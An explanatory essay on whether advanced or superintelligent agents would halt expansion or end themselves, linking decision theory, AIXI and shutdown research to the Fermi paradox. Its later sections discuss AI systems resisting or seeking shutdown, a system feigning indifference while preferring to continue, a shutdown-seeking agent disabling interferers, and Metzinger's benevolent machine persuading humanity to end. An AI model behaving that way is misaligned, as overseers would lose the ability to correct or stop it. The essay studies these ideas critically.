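# Would superintelligent or post-biological agents dismantle themselves or stop expanding? The arguments and the evidence from the Fermi paradox

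## What is the argument that advanced minds stop, and what does it assume?

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many chances for technological life to arise in an old galaxy and the absence of any observed sign of it. Some proposed resolutions concern biology or engineering, such as that life may almost never begin or that the distances between stars may be too great to cross. Others depend on what advanced minds choose to do. On one such view, a sufficiently advanced mind finishes what it wanted to do, perhaps after turning a limited amount of matter into computation or art, and then stops acquiring more or ends its own existence. Its proponents usually add that this explains why astronomers find no engineered stars or galaxies.

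The argument concerns hypothetical agents that are usually both superintelligent and post-biological. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A post-biological agent runs on engineered hardware, whether it began as a machine or descends from living beings. A simple self-copying space probe, for example, would be post-biological but not superintelligent. A mind that is both could wait out journeys of many thousands of years, and would have had plenty of time to consider whether to make them.

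### Fermi's question and the age of the galaxy

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, but he published nothing on the subject. The astrophysicist Michael Hart made the argument that now carries Fermi's name 25 years later, followed by the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called "Fact A": no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He reasoned that if such beings had arisen elsewhere in the galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, as humans colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) distinguishes this argument from Fermi's question, which allows answers other than nonexistence,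 such as that advanced minds stop.

Hart sorted the alternatives to his conclusion into four groups. Physical explanations hold that interstellar travel is infeasible, sociological ones that extraterrestrials chose not to come, temporal ones that they have not had time, and the rest that they came but are not observed here today. The idea that advanced minds stop is a sociological explanation. Hart discussed an early form of it, the "Contemplation Hypothesis", in which advanced civilizations care mainly about spiritual contemplation, and mentioned a variant in which they care mainly about art. He rejected both because they would have to hold for every species in the galaxy at every stage of its history.

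The temporal explanation is the one we can test with arithmetic. The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. A craft would cross it in 10 million years at 1% of the speed of light, or in 1 million years at 10%. These times are 0.1% and 0.01% of the galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) uses the same figures for uncrewed probes and estimates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy. A solar collector one kilometre square could gather that much in space within hours.

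Hart imagined expeditions from Earth to the 100 nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with each colony later sending out its own. Without pauses, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts before launching the next, the time roughly doubles. So any civilization that set out more than 2 million years ago has had time to arrive. The temporal explanation therefore requires that the galaxy took about 10 billion years to produce its first spacefaring species, and then less than 2 million years to produce the second, humanity.

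Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* that much slower ships would change the figures, but the explanation would still fail. They assumed ships no faster than today's interplanetary probes (0.01% of the speed of light), with a range of about 33 light-years. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves. Stars drift past one another at about the speed of these ships, so new targets keep coming into range, and the colonized systems themselves spread through the galaxy like one gas mixing into another. Colonizing the galaxy this way would take at most 100 million to 1 billion years, no more than a tenth of its age.

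Tipler first replaced the colonists with machines in his 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that he already suggested then that expansion should have filled most of the universe, not only one galaxy. Tipler restates the mechanism in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007). A civilization pays for one probe, a present-day rocket carrying a computer with human-level intelligence and the ability to copy itself. The probe reaches the nearest star in 40,000 years, builds several copies of itself out of asteroids, and sends them to further stars, where they do the same. Every star system in the galaxy has a probe within 100 million years, or within a few million if the rockets reach a tenth of the speed of light.

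Tipler's machines would save on cost but be hard to engineer. As *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* points out, they would have to run for hundreds of millions of years without deviating from their instructions or evolving, and work in places where no life could survive. Fact A also describes only the present. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) models a galaxy in which settlements die and others replace them, and estimates how likely Earth is to go a million years or more without an encounter. Such a gap is very improbable where most systems already have settlers and habitable targets lie close together, but it is not improbable everywhere.

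*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) reduces the reasoning of Hart and his followers to two premises: extraterrestrials are absent from the Solar System, and they have had, all else being equal, more than enough time to visit it. The view that advanced minds stop accepts both premises but disputes that all else is equal. It holds that extraterrestrials could have made the trip in the time available, but none wanted to.

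Tipler anticipated this and denied it. He claimed that almost any motivation would lead a capable species to launch that one probe. Even a species that wanted only to talk to others would do better with a probe than with radio, since it would otherwise have to beam signals at many stars for many thousands of years, while the probes would reach every system by themselves. The example relies on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve a final goal. Here the final goal is conversation, and the instrumental goal is a presence in every star system. Agents with no final goals in common might still share instrumental ones, so an agent with no interest in empire might still expand.

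### What continued growth would look like from Earth

Fact A concerns the Solar System. The claim that advanced minds stop usually also relies on a second observation, that distant stars and galaxies look natural. Interpreting that observation requires some account of what an unnatural star or galaxy would look like.

The standard scale comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilizations by the power they use. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) quotes his definitions, and *Starry Messages* (2010) gives them in watts. A Type I civilization was close to the level Earth had then reached, at 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilization harnesses the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun, and a Type III civilization harnesses that of its galaxy, on the order of 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Later writers changed the definition of Type I. In *A Less Terrifying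 Universe?* (2025), a Type I civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, which is a much higher threshold. Humanity has not reached it, though it passed Kardashev's figure long ago.

Carl Sagan turned the three types into a continuous scale on which each 0.1 is roughly a tenfold increase in power. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) places humanity at 0.7, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) finds published values from 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the definition.

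The usual picture of a Type II civilization includes a Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. This is a structure, or more plausibly a swarm of separate collectors, that intercepts most of a star's light. It is the best-known example of stellar engineering, meaning construction on the scale of a star's output or mass. The amount of material needed seems feasible. Wright and colleagues calculate that Jupiter has the volume of a solid shell more than five metres thick with a radius equal to the Earth's distance from the Sun. They also see no need for a master plan, since a swarm might build up as many independent groups each met their own energy needs.

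A civilization would find its waste heat much harder to hide than its purposes. The energy it uses, unless stored, leaves as waste heat, a less useful form of energy that is normally radiated in the infrared. A swarm that absorbs a star's whole output must eventually radiate the same power. At the distance of Earth's orbit, its surfaces would settle at a few hundred kelvin, so the star would fade in visible light and shine in the mid-infrared. A galaxy full of such stars would do the same. Searching for waste heat is attractive because it requires few assumptions about alien psychology. Wright and colleagues assume the conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics, and the impossibility of travel much faster than light. They list exceptions, including agents that release heat at very low temperatures or as neutrinos.

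Tipler expected an even more conspicuous sign. An occupied galaxy would begin to disappear, because life that could convert any matter to its own use would take apart planets and then stars. No one has seen a galaxy in this condition, and he counts that as evidence that humans are unique.

### Five outcomes that writers often run together

"Advanced civilizations go quiet" can describe at least five different histories, and they do not all involve stopping.

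Self-dismantling means that an agent deliberately ends its own operation, including by using its own matter for its goal. A machine whose goal was to make as many bronze statues as possible might finally melt down the foundry and itself. An agent that does this before building anything large leaves no sign in the sky. If it has already built collectors around a star, they will go on absorbing light and glowing in the infrared even if nobody uses the power.

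Halting means ceasing to acquire further matter, energy or territory while continuing to exist. What astronomers would see depends on how much the agent had acquired before it halted. If it used only a small part of one planet's energy, no waste-heat search would find it. If it stopped at one star, it would appear as a single odd infrared source among some hundred billion stars. If it halted after filling its galaxy, it would be among the easiest artificial objects to detect. Unlike self-dismantling, which the agent cannot reverse, halting requires it to keep declining to expand for as long as it exists, which could be billions of years.

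An agent might instead concentrate its activity in a small region of very dense and efficient computation. Its abilities could keep growing while its territory shrank. The computation would still use power and produce heat, so the region would not be completely dark, but one compact source is far harder to notice than a galaxy with its starlight missing.

In the waiting strategy, which the literature calls "aestivation", the agent postpones most of its computing until the universe has cooled and each unit of energy allows more computation. The quiet is temporary, and it lasts only if the agent does nothing conspicuous in the meantime to gather or protect the fuel it is saving.

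Ivliev thinks that a civilization with autonomous industry in space would expand quietly, placing backups around other stars because they would take few resources and be very useful. He pictures small probes, archives and repair systems that use little power and copy themselves only within limits. Such an expansion would not make a galaxy glow in the infrared. It should, however, leave artefacts in or near the Solar System, and Ivliev accepts that their absence is informative. Quiet expansion therefore explains why distant galaxies look natural much better than it explains Fact A.

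All five outcomes are compatible with a sky that shows no stellar engineering, if the agent never captures a large share of the starlight around it. Only self-dismantling and halting count as stopping in the argument's sense. An agent that waits or turns inward is still pursuing its goals in a way it believes is better, and one that expands quietly is still acquiring resources.

### The argument in premises

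With these terms in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Civilizations capable of stellar engineering arose long ago and in large numbers.
2. If they had gone on acquiring resources, astronomers on Earth would see the results.
3. Astronomers see no such results.
4. The best explanation is that minds of this kind stop.
5. Stopping is therefore what a highly rational mind does.

Hart accepts the silence and the short crossing times but rejects premise 1, inferring that the civilizations never existed. The usual argument for the premise is that the galaxy is large and old. *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how life could spread between galaxies, notes that if intelligence arose on even one suitable world in a billion, the Milky Way would have hundreds of intelligent species, most of them considerably more advanced than humanity because Earth formed late. But nobody knows the fraction. Tipler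 cites the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of intelligence evolving on an Earthlike planet that already has single-celled life is below one in 10 to the power of a million. If that is even roughly right, premise 1 is false and there is no alien behaviour to explain.

Premise 2 is based on the physics of waste heat, and it fails for agents covered by one of its exceptions. Premise 3 is based on what surveys have found so far, within the limits of their sensitivity.

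Premises 1 to 3 do not establish premise 4. They imply only that capable civilizations did not keep acquiring resources on a visible scale, which could also be the result of war, accident, waiting, turning inward or quiet expansion. To be the best explanation, voluntary stopping has to explain this better than all of these alternatives. It also has to hold for nearly every civilization and nearly every faction within it, since one persistent exception could fill the galaxy. Wright and colleagues call neglecting this requirement the "monocultural fallacy", and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* cites their doubts about any solution that depends on universal choices.

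Premise 5 adds the word "rational", which nothing in the earlier premises justifies. Even if every advanced mind stopped, the cause could be a shared defect or an external limit. Concluding that stopping is rational requires a separate argument for why a mind that reasoned well would choose to stop.

Several writers offer different accounts of this kind. Sascha Vongehr comes nearest to asserting the whole chain. In a 2013 chapter on rational and global suicide, whose abstract appears on Science 2.0, he claims that decision theory leads rational agents to conclude they should end themselves, and that harmonious societies which "improved" themselves away solve the Fermi paradox. In John Smart's 2012 transcension hypothesis, advanced civilizations move inward to dense, efficient computation. Martin Rees and Mario Livio, both astrophysicists, suggest that machine minds free of Darwinian competition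 may lack the aggression and urge to expand that evolution gave living things. Sergey Popov, whose 2026 article Ivliev summarizes and disputes, argues that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in galactic expansion if the motives for it were mainly prestige and romance. Only Vongehr argues that advanced minds would dismantle themselves. Popov, Rees and Livio describe something closer to halting, and Smart's civilizations do not strictly stop.

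The argument contains two inferences that run in opposite directions. The first is that if a highly rational mind would stop, a galaxy populated by such minds would look empty. Whether a rational mind would stop can be tested with decision theory, ethics and the physics of computation, but not with telescopes. The second inference is that because the galaxy looks empty, highly rational minds probably stop. Its strength depends on how much more probable an empty-looking galaxy is if such minds stop than if they are rare, short-lived or hard to see.

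Either inference can fail while the other holds. Perhaps reason does recommend stopping, but humanity is the first technological species in its galaxy, so the silence has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Or perhaps capable civilizations were common and all of them fell to war, so the silence reflects how they behaved but is not evidence of what a rational mind would do. The argument becomes circular if the empty sky is the only reason to think that rational minds stop, and the claim that they stop is the only reason to attribute the empty sky to stopping.

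## Can it be rational for an agent to end itself?

The claim that a highly rational mind would end itself needs an argument that does not start from the lack of evidence for alien civilizations. The nearest human question is whether suicide can be rational, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the lasting philosophical controversies about suicide. David Hume thought it could be, and wrote in *Of Suicide* (1777) that age, sickness or misfortune may make life worse than annihilation. Whether life is worse than annihilation varies from person to person, so an argument about advanced minds in general would have to show that it is worse for nearly all of them.

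In this debate, "rational" has the meaning it has in decision theory: a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. This narrow definition takes the agent's goals as given, so whether a wiser agent would come to think existence itself bad is a question for ethics.

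### Vongehr's example

In his 2013 chapter "Rational Suicide and Global Suicide in the Amor Fati of Modal Totality", Sascha Vongehr makes the general claim that rational agents "should" kill themselves. The claims and figures below come only from his Science 2.0 summary of the 40-page chapter, which gives the abstract, the section headings and one worked example.

The agent in the example has two options. If it goes on living, it has a 0.7 chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 0.3 chance of an outcome worth −3:

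0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2

If it tries to kill itself, it succeeds with probability 0.9, and Vongehr scores success at 0. With probability 0.1 it fails, loses one unit of utility, and can try again at the same odds. It therefore expects to lose 0.1 from a first failure, 0.01 from a second, and so on:

0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) ≈ −0.111

Both results are negative, but −0.111 is the higher, so the agent chooses to die.

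The arithmetic is correct, but the margin is thin. If the chance of the good outcome were 0.73 instead of 0.70, living would be worth −0.08 and the agent would live. The example also leaves out that an agent that goes on living can usually reconsider, which is a reason not to die now if misfortune unfolds gradually. Suppose the loss of 3 came as three separate losses of 1. The agent could then wait and try to die only after the first loss, at a further expected loss of 0.111. Living would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.111, or about 0.37, which is much better than dying at once.

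### What the zero stands for

The more important assumption is that death scores 0. If death instead scores *d*, the suicide option is worth *d* − 0.111, because the agent repeats its attempt until it succeeds and so is certain to die. Living is better whenever *d* is below about −0.089. An agent would therefore choose to live even if it counted its death as a loss only a tenth as large as the gain from the good outcome.

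Decision theory does not require *d* to be 0. Utility is like temperature in degrees Celsius, in that the zero point is a convention and only differences carry information. If we add 10 to the utility of every outcome, including death, living is worth 9.8 and suicide about 9.89, but the difference between them and the resulting choice stay the same. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number would not change the choice either.

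Suppose instead that 1 is added only to the two outcomes in which the agent goes on living. They become 2 and −2, so living is worth 0.8. Suicide is still worth −0.111, so living is now the better choice. If 1 is also added to each failed attempt, on the grounds that the agent is alive during it, suicide rises to 0, which is still worse than living. This second change makes life better relative to death, so it is not a change of scale.

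Setting the utility of death at 0 is a legitimate convention, but every other utility must then measure how much better or worse than death an outcome is. On that reading, Vongehr's figures describe an agent whose future is, on average, worse than being dead. Under decision theory, such an agent should end its life if the process of dying would be less bad than that future. So it can be rational for an agent to end itself, as Hume thought. But the example gives no reason to think that rational agents generally face a future like this one, and the claim that rational agents "should" kill themselves depends on that assumption.

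### Death as missing probability

In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's well-known mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, the zero value of death follows from the mathematics, without anyone choosing it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines this case. AIXI acts, receives a percept (an observation together with a numerical reward), and acts again. To predict its next percept, it considers every computable account of its environment that fits its experience so far, and gives simpler accounts more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no real computer could run it.

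Some of the accounts that AIXI considers are programs that eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Its probabilities for the next percept may therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. For example, if an account gives one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3, and all others 0, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying at that step. An agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to and never acts again.

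They then prove that an agent of this kind behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. No one has to program this in, because expected reward is a sum over the percepts the agent might receive, and nothing more is added to the sum once the percepts stop.

Two more theorems apply to a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has a nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Death is the worst outcome for the agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Adding a constant to every reward ordinarily doesn't change what such an agent does, but it does here because the constant is added only at steps when the agent is alive, as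 in the altered version of Vongehr's example.

The same thing happens when death is a risk and not a certainty. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a small example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At every step, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous action with a reward of 2 but a one-half chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The first reward counts for half its size, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth two-thirds, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Playing safe is then worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the perilous action, even though its intelligence and options are the same as before.

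Wyeth and Hutter doubt, however, that missing probability should count as death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. When a program stops making predictions, the agent may simply not know what comes next. They explore a rule under which the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst future that its rewards allow. If rewards are zero or above, that future is zero reward forever, and the results match the earlier theory. If all rewards are negative, the results differ because the worst future is the lowest reward forever. That lowest reward shifts along with the others, so adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the agent's choices. The suicidal agent therefore depends on one interpretation of the mathematics, and Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have settled which interpretation is right. They also admit that ignorance by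 itself does not justify pessimism.

Martin and colleagues also found that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its environment is safe. Its estimate of the danger along the path it is actually taking falls towards zero, even if the danger is real. For example, an agent might start out believing that it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one that kills it with a probability of 10% at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it would give the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%. This happens because each step it survives is evidence of safety, and it cannot learn from its own death, the one event that would decisively show the world to be dangerous.

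This confidence covers only what the agent has done. An agent that always walks past a cliff may go on believing that jumping would kill it, because it has never jumped. An agent that wanted to die and learned as AIXI does would grow less sure that it could die with each failed attempt. Vongehr's agent, by contrast, gives its next attempt a 0.9 chance of success however many have failed.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could give a machine negative rewards so that it would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal machine would itself be a hazard. Greater intelligence would lead to self-termination in this scheme, but only by giving the machine the means. The motive would come from the negative rewards its designers chose, and a machine with positive rewards would use the same intelligence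 to stay alive.

### When an agent cares about the world it leaves behind

A reward-maximizing agent values only the reward signals it receives, so nothing that happens after the last signal can make its death better or worse. People often care about what happens after they die. A parent who buys life insurance, for example, prefers that the family have money if the parent dies. An agent that values states of the world in this way does not have to assign its death a value of 0, because the value of its death is the value it places on the world that follows.

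Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI allows for something similar. It replaces the sum of rewards with a utility for each whole history of the agent's actions and percepts, including histories that end in the agent's death. Whoever specifies the agent must therefore decide what utility to give those histories. They could rank a history that ends just after the agent completes a sea wall above one in which it lives longer but never builds the wall.

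An agent that values states of the world should end itself if it expects its death to lead to a better world than any option in which it survives. This can happen if its existence hinders its goal, if its goal includes its own absence, or if a better successor can take over.

Suppose an agent wants a wetland to recover, and the heat from its own computers is warming the water. Its existence harms its goal, but it could move, run more slowly, or switch itself off for a century. In most such cases, switching off would be enough. Ending itself is best only if all of these options fall short, perhaps because someone else could seize the dormant machine and misuse it, or because the agent expects its own goals to change for the worse and cannot prevent it.

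An agent may instead want to stop existing as an end in itself. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposes building machines whose only final goal is to be shut down. The designers put obstacles in the machine's way and remove them in return for useful work. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. If the machine unexpectedly learned to hack, it would use that skill to open the safe and shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson point out that this goal is unusually easy to finish. After ending itself, an agent cannot keep checking whether it succeeded, as it could after making a thousand paperclips. It also cannot wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since, as Descartes argued, whatever is thinking exists.

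An agent that wants to end itself might still do a good deal of damage in the process. Goldstein and Robinson consider one that fears it will get only a single attempt, and so first tries to disable anyone who might interfere. They answer that a quick, reasonable attempt would usually be more reliable than a fight. They also mention an agent that might try to destroy the whole world because it regards all its copies, and everything similar to it, as itself. A machine that wanted only a temporary shutdown might build defences to protect itself while it was off.

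The remaining case is replacement. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026), a preprint about the design of AI systems, describes an AI system that has spent five years pursuing its final goal of preserving and expanding human knowledge. The system is open about its limitations and supports being replaced by a more capable system that could do this better. If its operators want to shut it down for a bad reason, it may resist, because the goal would suffer. A system that gives way to a successor has ended itself rationally, but its work continues, probably faster. If that work includes building collectors around stars, a distant astronomer would see no difference. Replacement can therefore explain why a particular agent ends itself, but not why we see no signs of extraterrestrial technology.

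An agent may have a good reason to end itself at some point but no best time to do it. Wyeth and Hutter describe a decision of this kind, in which an agent can press a button once and gets a reward of 1 − 1/*t* for pressing it at step *t*. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. The agent should clearly press the button eventually, yet waiting one step longer is always better. An agent that planned to use its own body as the last raw material for its goal could face the same problem if another day's work always improved the result a little.

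### Is death the most stable form of rationality?

Vongehr goes beyond his numerical example, calling death "the maximally stable rationality" in one of the chapter's headings and writing in the abstract that irrationality is necessary for existence. On this view, every agent that survives is already irrational, whether or not it knows it, so it does not have to choose irrationality through the kind of existentialist leap of faith that Albert Camus criticized as "philosophical suicide".

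Death is stable in the sense that a dead agent will never change its mind. If a process has a state it can never leave, and the chance of entering it at each step never falls below some fixed positive amount, the process will eventually end up there. But this fact about probability gives no agent a reason to enter the state early. A collapsed bridge is also more stable than a standing one. A dead agent has no beliefs, goals or actions to assess as rational or irrational, so it is hard to see how its condition could be a form of rationality.

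The claim that irrationality is necessary for existence assumes that living is always worse than dying for every agent, which the numerical example does not establish. Without that premise, an agent that expects a good future and chooses to live is making no mistake. Accepting the premise creates a problem for Vongehr's own solution to the Fermi paradox, because agents that reason well would remove themselves and leave those that reason badly free to spread. Vongehr replies that whole systems, such as biospheres, evolve differently from the competing individuals inside them, and that a harmonious society can improve itself out of existence, though all of its members would have to go along.

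Vongehr's other argument, the "complacency argument", starts from the plenitude principle, the doctrine that everything possible exists. If that is true, an agent has no reason to bother achieving anything, because whatever it achieves or fails to achieve exists somewhere anyway. In the abstract, he presents this argument as a contributing explanation of the silence and the harmonious society as the main one.

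The plenitude principle is a large assumption, but even if it is true, it gives an agent no reason to prefer death. If nothing an agent does matters, then killing itself does not matter either. Living and dying would be worth the same, and the difference between −0.2 and −0.111 in the example would disappear. Suicide also takes some effort, which such an agent would have no reason to make. Complacency could at most lead it to halt, and only if carrying on took more effort than stopping.

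It is also unclear whether plenitude, the view that everything possible exists, would make action pointless. An agent that wanted a certain symphony to exist at least once, anywhere in reality, would already have what it wants. But most goals are about particular places and people. Someone who pulls a child out of a river wants this child to live, whatever happens to other children in other worlds. Plenitude removes every reason to act only for agents whose goals are all of the "somewhere, at least once" kind, and high intelligence does not restrict an agent to such goals.

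### Indifference to survival

An agent that does not care whether it survives is easy to confuse with one that wants to die. Mao's preprint, whose subtitle includes the phrase "The Suicidal AI", keeps them apart. Mao wants AI systems to be indifferent to their own continuation, and takes as a model some features of the suicidal state of mind, such as the loss of any attachment to one's own future, without the suffering and without any wish to endorse suicide. The definition compares two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, that are identical except that the agent is operating in one of them and not in the other. If *U* is the agent's utility and *G* measures how far its final goal is achieved, the agent is indifferent to its existence when

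*U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)*

for every such pair. Its operation has no value to the agent beyond its effect on the goal.

This condition is weaker than it may appear. An agent that wants only paperclips satisfies it, because the agent places no separate value on its own operation. It may still fight hard to survive for instrumental reasons, since more paperclips will exist if it does. To address this, Mao proposes an additional rule that forbids the agent to treat its own existence as a variable in its plans. A capable agent might get round the rule by planning for "task continuity" or "resource availability" instead, which Mao leaves as an open problem. Mao also distinguishes real indifference from a state in which a system has learned to act indifferent while still preferring to continue. The two would be hard to tell apart from the outside.

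Elliott Thornley has shown how easily an agent can stop being indifferent to its own shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proved theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when this means giving up other things they value. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) explains the idea with an agent that is exactly indifferent between a shorter life and a longer one. If the longer life becomes slightly better, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the shorter one becomes slightly better, the agent may seek shutdown. In Vongehr's example, the agent is indifferent when it scores its death at about −0.089, and any change in its prospects makes it prefer one option or the other.

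Thornley avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that an agent can rank all its options against one another. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between either of them and pistachio. Thornley wants to train agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would not choose a longer life for being better, however much better it became, and it would act as if it were certain that it could not influence when it would be shut down.

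Some philosophers consider preferences of this kind irrational because a series of trades can lead an agent with them to pay for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, and that an engineer need not care whether philosophers call that rational. The dispute matters more for an argument about what perfectly rational minds would do. If the critics are right, a rational agent can be indifferent to its survival only if its values happen to balance exactly.

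Even a secure indifference to how long it lives would not make an agent stop expanding. If one of Thornley's agents wanted paperclips, it would make no effort to prolong or shorten its life, but within a life of any given length it would still prefer more paperclips to fewer. If self-copying probes were the best way to get them, it would have a reason to launch the probes.

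## Would a wiser mind conclude that existence is not worth continuing?

Decision theory takes an agent's goals as given, so we cannot use it to determine whether a wiser agent would keep them. The nihilistic argument is that a mind that understood where its goals came from would stop caring about them. The pessimistic argument is that a mind that understood suffering would judge that sentient life should end. If either is right, wiser minds are more likely to dismantle themselves or stop expanding, and the most advanced minds are the least likely to fill a galaxy.

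### Does a mind lose the goals it sees through?

Evolution made humans want to survive, and a machine's goals come from its designers or its training. According to the nihilistic argument, a superintelligence that learned where its goals came from and found no deeper justification for any of them would lose them, and would then have no reason to act.

*Death, Existentialism, and AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that a friendly AI might conclude that existence is not worth continuing. It suggests that humans have a "life-bias", which leads them to prolong their lives or believe in higher purposes, and that nihilism comes naturally once someone exposes the bias. A superintelligence might then reach existential problems that nobody can answer. The post offers no evidence for this worry. Its author admits to having no research on life-bias to cite, and gives no source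 for the claim that more intelligent people are more likely to kill themselves.

Two centuries earlier, Arthur Schopenhauer gave a fuller account of how insight might weaken desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer* explains that he took the inner nature of everything to be Will, a blind striving with no goal. In his view, someone who grasps that all people are expressions of the same Will sees that personal desires rest on an illusion of separateness, and those desires lose much of their force. A person who goes further gives up the will to live altogether and becomes an ascetic. Yet Schopenhauer admitted that the ascetic must struggle terribly against instinct, which suggests that insight alone does not remove desire.

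Eduard von Hartmann, a German pessimist of the next generation, denied that it could. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), excerpted in the online collection The Ethics of Suicide, he argues that knowledge never suppresses a desire directly and can only weaken it by arousing an opposing one. In his example, a man who seeks honour realizes that the people whose recognition he wants are fools. His ambition may fade, but only because the discovery arouses a contrary desire, such as a wish not to be admired by fools.

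The orthogonality thesis makes the same separation between knowledge and desire. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, which could use its planning skill to count sand however good it became at planning.

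Suppose this machine learns that its programmers picked Boracay from a holiday brochure. It now knows that its goal was chosen arbitrarily. It would give up counting for that reason only if it also wanted its goals not to be arbitrary, and all it wants is to count sand.

Humans sometimes lose a goal when they learn something about it. A man who fasts to please a god may stop when he loses his faith, but fasting was only an instrumental goal for him. Other people want their lives to matter in some larger scheme and are shaken to find that they do not. An advanced mind could have a goal like this. Bostrom accepts that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion. An agent that wanted to be moved only by goals with an ultimate justification could end up with no goals.

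Most agents, however, would have an instrumental reason to protect their goals from change, because they are more likely to achieve their present goals if they still have them later. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. If the sand-counter foresaw that philosophy would weaken its interest in sand, it would have a reason to avoid philosophy.

Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones anyone will build. He adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. A superintelligence that loses its goals on reflection is as possible as one that keeps them. The thesis therefore counts against the claim that intelligence must lead to nihilism, but it doesn't rule out that most civilizations happen to build minds that lose their goals. Even then, a mind without goals would have no reason to dismantle itself or to recall any self-copying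 probes it had already launched.

### Metzinger's thought experiment

The pessimistic argument avoids this difficulty because the mind in question keeps a goal, and acts on it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives the best-known version that involves a superintelligence. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence has negative value, so that people should not have children. In the scenario that Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes, a machine reaches this view out of kindness:

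1. A superintelligence comes to exceed humans in every domain, including moral reasoning, and humans accept it as an authority on ethics.
2. It is benevolent and fully respects human interests and values, so the scenario does not depend on anyone having given it the wrong goals.
3. It discovers that the lives of sentient beings on Earth contain far more suffering and frustration than those beings could ever find out for themselves, and that almost none of them reach even a neutral balance.
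4. It also discovers that suffering is more than happiness with a minus sign. Suffering comes with an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, and most people already think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier.
5. It infers that humans implicitly value reducing suffering above increasing happiness, and decides to minimize suffering.
6. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
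7. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger does not spell out what this last decision involves. He notes that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and do not want to kill anyone, and he imagines the machine gently trying to persuade humanity to bring the biological phase of life to a peaceful end. He expects that humans would immediately declare war on the machine.

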